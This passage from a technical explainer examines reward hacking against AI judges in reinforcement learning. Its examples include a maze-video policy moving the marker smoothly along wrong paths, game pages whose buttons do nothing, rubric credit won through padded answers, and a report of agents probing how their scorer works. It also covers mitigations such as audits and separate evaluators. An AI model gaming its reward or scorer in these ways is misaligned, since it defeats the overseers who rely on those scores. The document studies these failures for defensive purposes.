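In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The expert preferred the second answer because the first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but noted that the second failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second answer. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the expert's four points, while those from o3-mini matched none. The smaller model cited the emoji and clear labels, and gave the second answer credit for being labelled in a heading as within the limit, without checking the length.

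Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, which is hard to interpret on its own. If an expert gave seven reasons, a judge limited to five could match at most 71% of them, and a good reason that the expert hadn't mentioned received no credit. Two people can also prefer the same answer for different reasons. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is therefore more informative than how far either model scored below 1.

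The researchers call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that often refers to a model that deliberately appears to share its developers' goals. The problem they describe doesn't require intent, because training on verdicts alone will reinforce a shortcut that usually gives the right verdict.

The experiment tested this by training judges in two ways, with the same base models and pipeline. One version received a reward only for the right verdict. The other received that reward multiplied by a score for how well its reasons matched the human ones, so a right verdict with no matching reasons received nothing. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of paired answers.

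| Base model | Reward for the judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

This is a well-controlled test of adding a component, but the component is added to the reward that trains the judge, not to the score the judge later gives. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which came from different annotators, the gain was much smaller, from 0.24 to 0.25.

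Training also changed the kind of reasons the judge gave. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts alone raised this share to 62%, while training on both verdicts and reasons nearly eliminated it. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but this didn't work because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

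### Scores that are too high

A judge can also inflate scores for one kind of output while scoring the rest sensibly. *CogEvol* (2026), a report from a company of the same name and Tsinghua University, describes such a case with models that generate slides and interactive teaching pages. The original reward for the pages used only still images to score visual quality, content and layout on different screens, so a game with an attractive opening screen could earn a high score even if its buttons did nothing.

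After training on this reward, a 27-billion-parameter model's game score fell by 9.7 points. When the team rescored the same model using a browser that operated the controls, the drop was 36 points, to 18.8 out of 100. A model trained with the new reward scored 57.6.

On the other types of page, the two models each improved by an average of 3.2 points. Games make up only 60 of the 500 pages in the team's benchmark, so a judge that got every game wrong could still agree with people on most of the pages.

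An earlier revision of the judge lowered all scores by about 25 points. A uniform shift like this matters less because GRPO cancels it. But if a judge is too generous only to games that look good and don't work, training produces more of those games.

Working controls count for only a quarter of the new reward, so a page whose controls don't work would still earn 0.75 if it scored perfectly on everything else. The team therefore added a gate for pages that fail outright, much like the one in the October robot judge.

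The evidence for the change from human testers is weaker than the evidence from automatic scores. Testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable in an earlier version and 3 of 30 in the new one. This favors the new version, but the prompts weren't identical, and samples this small could differ that much by chance.

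## What happens when a policy is trained on a combined score

Because training moves a policy towards whatever the judge overrates, an error that hardly affects a fixed test can end up dominating training. Suppose an untrained policy makes three kinds of cup video (the numbers are invented). In 20% of them the arm puts the red cup on the shelf, and the judge gives 0.8 because the footage is slightly blurred. In 79% the arm fails, and the judge gives 0.2. In the remaining 1% the cup jumps onto the shelf by itself in perfectly clean footage, and the judge gives 1. The judge is right about 99% of the videos. Ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original policy $\pi_0$ would produce

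$$\pi_b(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{b\,r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of output $y$ and $b$ is the strength of the optimisation.

| Strength $b$ | Real successes | Failures | Jumping cup | Average reward | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.33 | 99% |
| 5 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.73 | 90% |
| 8 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 0.82 | 81% |
| 20 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.95 | 27% |

The average reward rises with each row of the table, but real successes peak and then fall. In the last row, the jumping cup is 73 times as common as it was in the test set, so the judge's mistake about it counts 73 times as much.

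Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, express the same idea as a bound. They study planners that generate a video of each possible action and choose the action with the best predicted result. A planner's regret is how far its choices fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_{\pi} \rVert + \mathbb{E}\left[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_{\pi}(x)\right]$$

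$\varepsilon$ is the model's error on recorded data, and $\alpha_\pi$ is how likely the planner $\pi$ is to take an action, divided by how common that action is in the recordings. The starred terms belong to the best planner, and the last term is the difference in predicted value between the best planner's action and $\pi$'s. When the ratios are large, the bound allows large regret even if $\varepsilon$ is small. Kim and colleagues built a check from this bound. On a simulated tabletop task, decisions that passed the check had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the videos didn't identify the good decisions. They also warn that searching through more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially about actions rare in the data.

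### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and then falls. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then trained a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

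$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at distance $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. At $e$ times that distance, the gain falls back to zero.

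Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training and over-optimised by about the same amount.

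GRPO usually includes a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues, who used an older algorithm, PPO, found that such a penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but it did not change the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scores partly selects for positive noise, so the expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's, but it still rises. A constant bias can't explain the fall either, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, because it shifts the judge's whole curve by the same amount. The judge must be overrating something that the policy can keep adding. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*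 (2026) gives length, flattery and an answer's claims about its own quality as examples.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

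Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Comparisons can only help a policy choose among the responses they cover, and the expected best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution grows no faster than $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Beyond a certain point, a larger $K$ therefore adds nothing that the data can support.

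Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), though $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). This growth is very slow; doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and used no human labels, so the rule still needs testing on policies being trained.

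### Several components, several peaks

A combined reward makes it harder to decide when to stop training. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained the language model GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component of the reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. A separate evaluation score averaged other automatic measures of language quality and variety.

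When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a policy against either component alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's value where the evaluation score peaks its proxy point. The two components have different proxy points, so stopping a combined run at any one time may leave one component above its proxy point and the other below it. The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts.

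The peaks also depend on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both components, and its highest point wasn't where the two separate peaks would put it. They attribute this to correlation between the components. A simple invented formula shows how this can happen. Let $x$ and $y$ be how far training has pushed each component, and let true quality be

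$$E = x + y - \tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac12 xy$$

The last term represents a fault that both components reward, such as unnecessary length. With $y = 0$, quality peaks at $x = 1$, where $E = 0.5$, and the same is true of $y$ when $x = 0$. Setting both to 1 still gives only $E = 0.5$. Quality is highest when both are two thirds, where $E = 0.67$.

In place of fixed weights, Moskovitz and colleagues set a target $\theta_i$ for each component and let training adjust the weights:

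$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\ v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the policy's expected total for component $i$, and $\mu_i$ is that component's current weight. The weight grows while the component is below its target and shrinks towards zero once it is above. The main reward, $v_0$, can measure closeness to the original policy, so that the policy changes only as much as it must to reach the targets. A component can still rise past its target if increasing another one also increases it. A stricter version therefore requires each component to equal its target, which allows a negative weight to bring it back down.

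Moskovitz and colleagues report that these constraints prevented over-optimisation and improved the evaluation score, but their experiment used a small model, two components and no human ratings. Finding the targets also requires a trusted score, measured either across several complete training runs or repeatedly during one run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model by repeating the runs and taking the most cautious target.

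These constraints can't replace a gate, because they apply to the policy's average. A policy could meet an average physics target of 0.7 with perfect physics in 70% of its videos and impossible events in the other 30%. The October robot judge's failure gate acts on each video separately, but it doesn't stop the policy from raising a component's score past the point where it is useful.

Theorists are still working on the method. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a convergence guarantee for an idealised case, but it covers the average over training, and developers normally use the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the last policy.

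### What ensembles prevent

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same thing. Training can use their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states its main finding in its title. Eisenstein and others later reported, in the title of a paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

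As with component scores, an ensemble helps less when its models share errors. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating a particular trick. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the five scores will be too high only 0.03% of the time. If all five learned the same mistake from the same data, the lowest score will be too high 20% of the time, which is no better than using one model.

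Scoring a task in parts doesn't create an ensemble, because the parts measure different things. If the outcome score is wrongly high for the jumping cup, a visual-quality score won't reveal the error, because it doesn't measure the outcome. It will probably be high too, since the footage is clean.

### Purposeful wrong turns: Wan-R1

*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with programmed checks as the reward for a video policy. The policy receives a picture of a maze and generates a video of a ball or other marker moving from start to goal. It learned first from demonstrations, then through GRPO with eight videos per maze.

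The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, assessed whether each video solved the maze. The policy learned to make the marker move smoothly along wrong paths. Li and colleagues found almost the opposite behavior, near-static videos, but both exploit the same weakness, since the judge responded to how the video looked and didn't check the route. One video had visible glitches, yet the judge reported no "glitches, noise, or artifacts present" and gave it a perfect 1.0.

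For the programmed reward, a tracker follows the marker and a program compares its path with the best one:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{EM}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{PR}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{MF}}$$

$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if every step matches the best path and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{PR}}$ is the share of steps completed before the first mistake. $R_{\text{MF}}$ measures how much of the maze stays unchanged, because a policy could otherwise clear its path by removing walls. If the first mistake is at step six of ten and the maze stays intact, the reward is $0 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45$.

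The table gives results on regular grid mazes, in percent.

| Training | Exact path | Reached the goal | Steps before first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 |
| Then the judge as reward | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| Then exact match alone | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Then several checks | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |

Training on the judge's scores made the policy much worse. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is a small, older model, and a stronger one might have done better, but the difference from training on the programmed checks is large.

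The extra parts of the reward contributed little. Exact match alone brought 25 of the 28 points gained, although Liu and colleagues describe its improvement as limited because so few videos earn that reward. The percentages fit a test set of 72 mazes, so the policy trained on several checks solved two more than the one trained on exact match alone. The experiment strongly supports checking the route with a program but provides only weak evidence for splitting the score.

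Among the other maze types, the full method raised the exact-path rate from 38.9% to 90.3% on mazes with traps and from 65.3% to 94.4% on 3D mazes, but lowered it from 56.9% to 47.9% on mazes with curved paths. The share of videos that reached the goal, which the reward doesn't include, hardly changed on any type. The policy mostly learned to follow the best route, which the reward does score.

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the exact-path rate rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, while the share of the maze that stayed unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. Liu and colleagues say the drop needs further investigation. On these averages, the better paths add about 0.09 to the weighted reward and the damaged mazes subtract about 0.04, so such a trade would raise the total. A gate that required the maze to stay intact would have removed the incentive for this trade.

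A program can easily check a route through a maze because the best path is known. Liu and colleagues had no known best path for robot navigation, so they compared each generated video with a recording of a robot that a person had steered to the target. The reward combined the similarity of the frames, the timing of the movement, and the match between the first and last frames. Training with this reward roughly halved the original model's errors in predicting the robot's position. However, each training task needs its own recording, and a good route would score lower if it differed from the recorded one.

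### Rubric scores that rise while answers don't improve

Written answers rarely have one correct path to compare against, so a model usually checks them against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each answer met in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. The reward was a weighted sum, the rule that Lv and colleagues criticise for giving unearned credit. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, marked the same answers on the same rubrics.

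With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit but which all three panel members rejected. The next table compares these counts with the judge's errors on a fixed set of answers collected before training.

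| Judge | Subject | Fixed set: criteria wrongly passed | During training: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The first column counts all criteria and the second counts only new credits, so their denominators differ. But the second column also uses a stricter definition of an error, and the rise within it is clear. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credits GPT-4o-mini gave were wrong, although it had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria in the fixed set. The rise was also about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

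On HealthBench, a medical benchmark used as an outside check, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge assumed something that wasn't in the answer, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different point. Splitting compound criteria into single ones could help with the first group, but not with the other two. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same share of each model's errors. This suggests that an ensemble of the two would still miss some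 errors that both models make, though similar proportions don't prove that they fail on the same answers.

A better judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, strong models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while those without it preferred the original policy's. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that reward mentioning something, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. Human raters might disagree with these models' verdicts, but the pattern fits the very long answers to "My baby has a fever" in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

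Image generators have the same problem with partial rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies preference scores, which favour attractive pictures, and alignment scores, such as one that uses an object detector to check for the requested items. If the prompt asks for a red cup, an ugly picture of one can pass the detector, and an attractive picture of a blue cup can get a high preference score. Adding the scores covers both faults, but the policy can then exploit errors in either score. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that early stopping halts training before the images deteriorate but doesn't remove the cause.

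### Separate evaluators, audits and retraining

A separate evaluator can show when to stop training, as the panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues. In all four of their main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no sign of a problem. Using the panel's score to choose the best of about 18 checkpoints also optimizes somewhat for that score, but far less than hundreds of training updates would.

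The panel is expensive because it needs three calls to leading models for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The measure can't detect anything the rubric omits, because it compares the policy only with the same policy when shown the rubric.

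The evaluator should be a different model from the judge and be given a different question. The panel, using the rubric, found GPT-4o-mini's errors, but only judges without the rubric found the decline in overall quality. Capable agents may also investigate the scorer itself. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reported in August 2026 that agents in a real hacking incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

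Human audits are most efficient when people check the highest-scoring outputs. In the cup example, about ten of 1,000 videos from the untrained policy would show jumping cups. Ten videos chosen at random would have a 10% chance of including one, while the ten highest-scoring videos would probably all show them. But little experimental evidence supports this defence. Li and colleagues audited their June judge by hand more than 20 times, but they didn't train a second policy against the unaudited judge, so the effect of the audits on training is unknown.

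The evidence for correcting the judge is stronger. *CogEvol* got far better games after switching to a judge that operated the controls, although it redesigned the judge rather than retraining it on its mistakes.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to automate retraining of the reward model. The method samples several answers from a policy, keeps the ones that the reward model rates highly, and trains the reward model to rate them lower while still fitting the human preference data. It relies on those data to keep the reward model from lowering its ratings of good answers too. New human labels on the highest-scoring answers would more directly separate good answers from those that exploit the reward model, but they would cost more. The reward also changes as the policy trains, which makes it harder for training to converge.

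One correction is unlikely to be enough. If the judge in the cup example learned to score the jumping cup 0, real successes at $b = 20$ would rise from 27% to nearly 100%. But if one video in a million contained another fault that the judge scored at 1, 98% of the videos at $b = 80$ would have that fault. Stronger optimisation makes rarer errors common, so audits and corrections have to continue throughout training.
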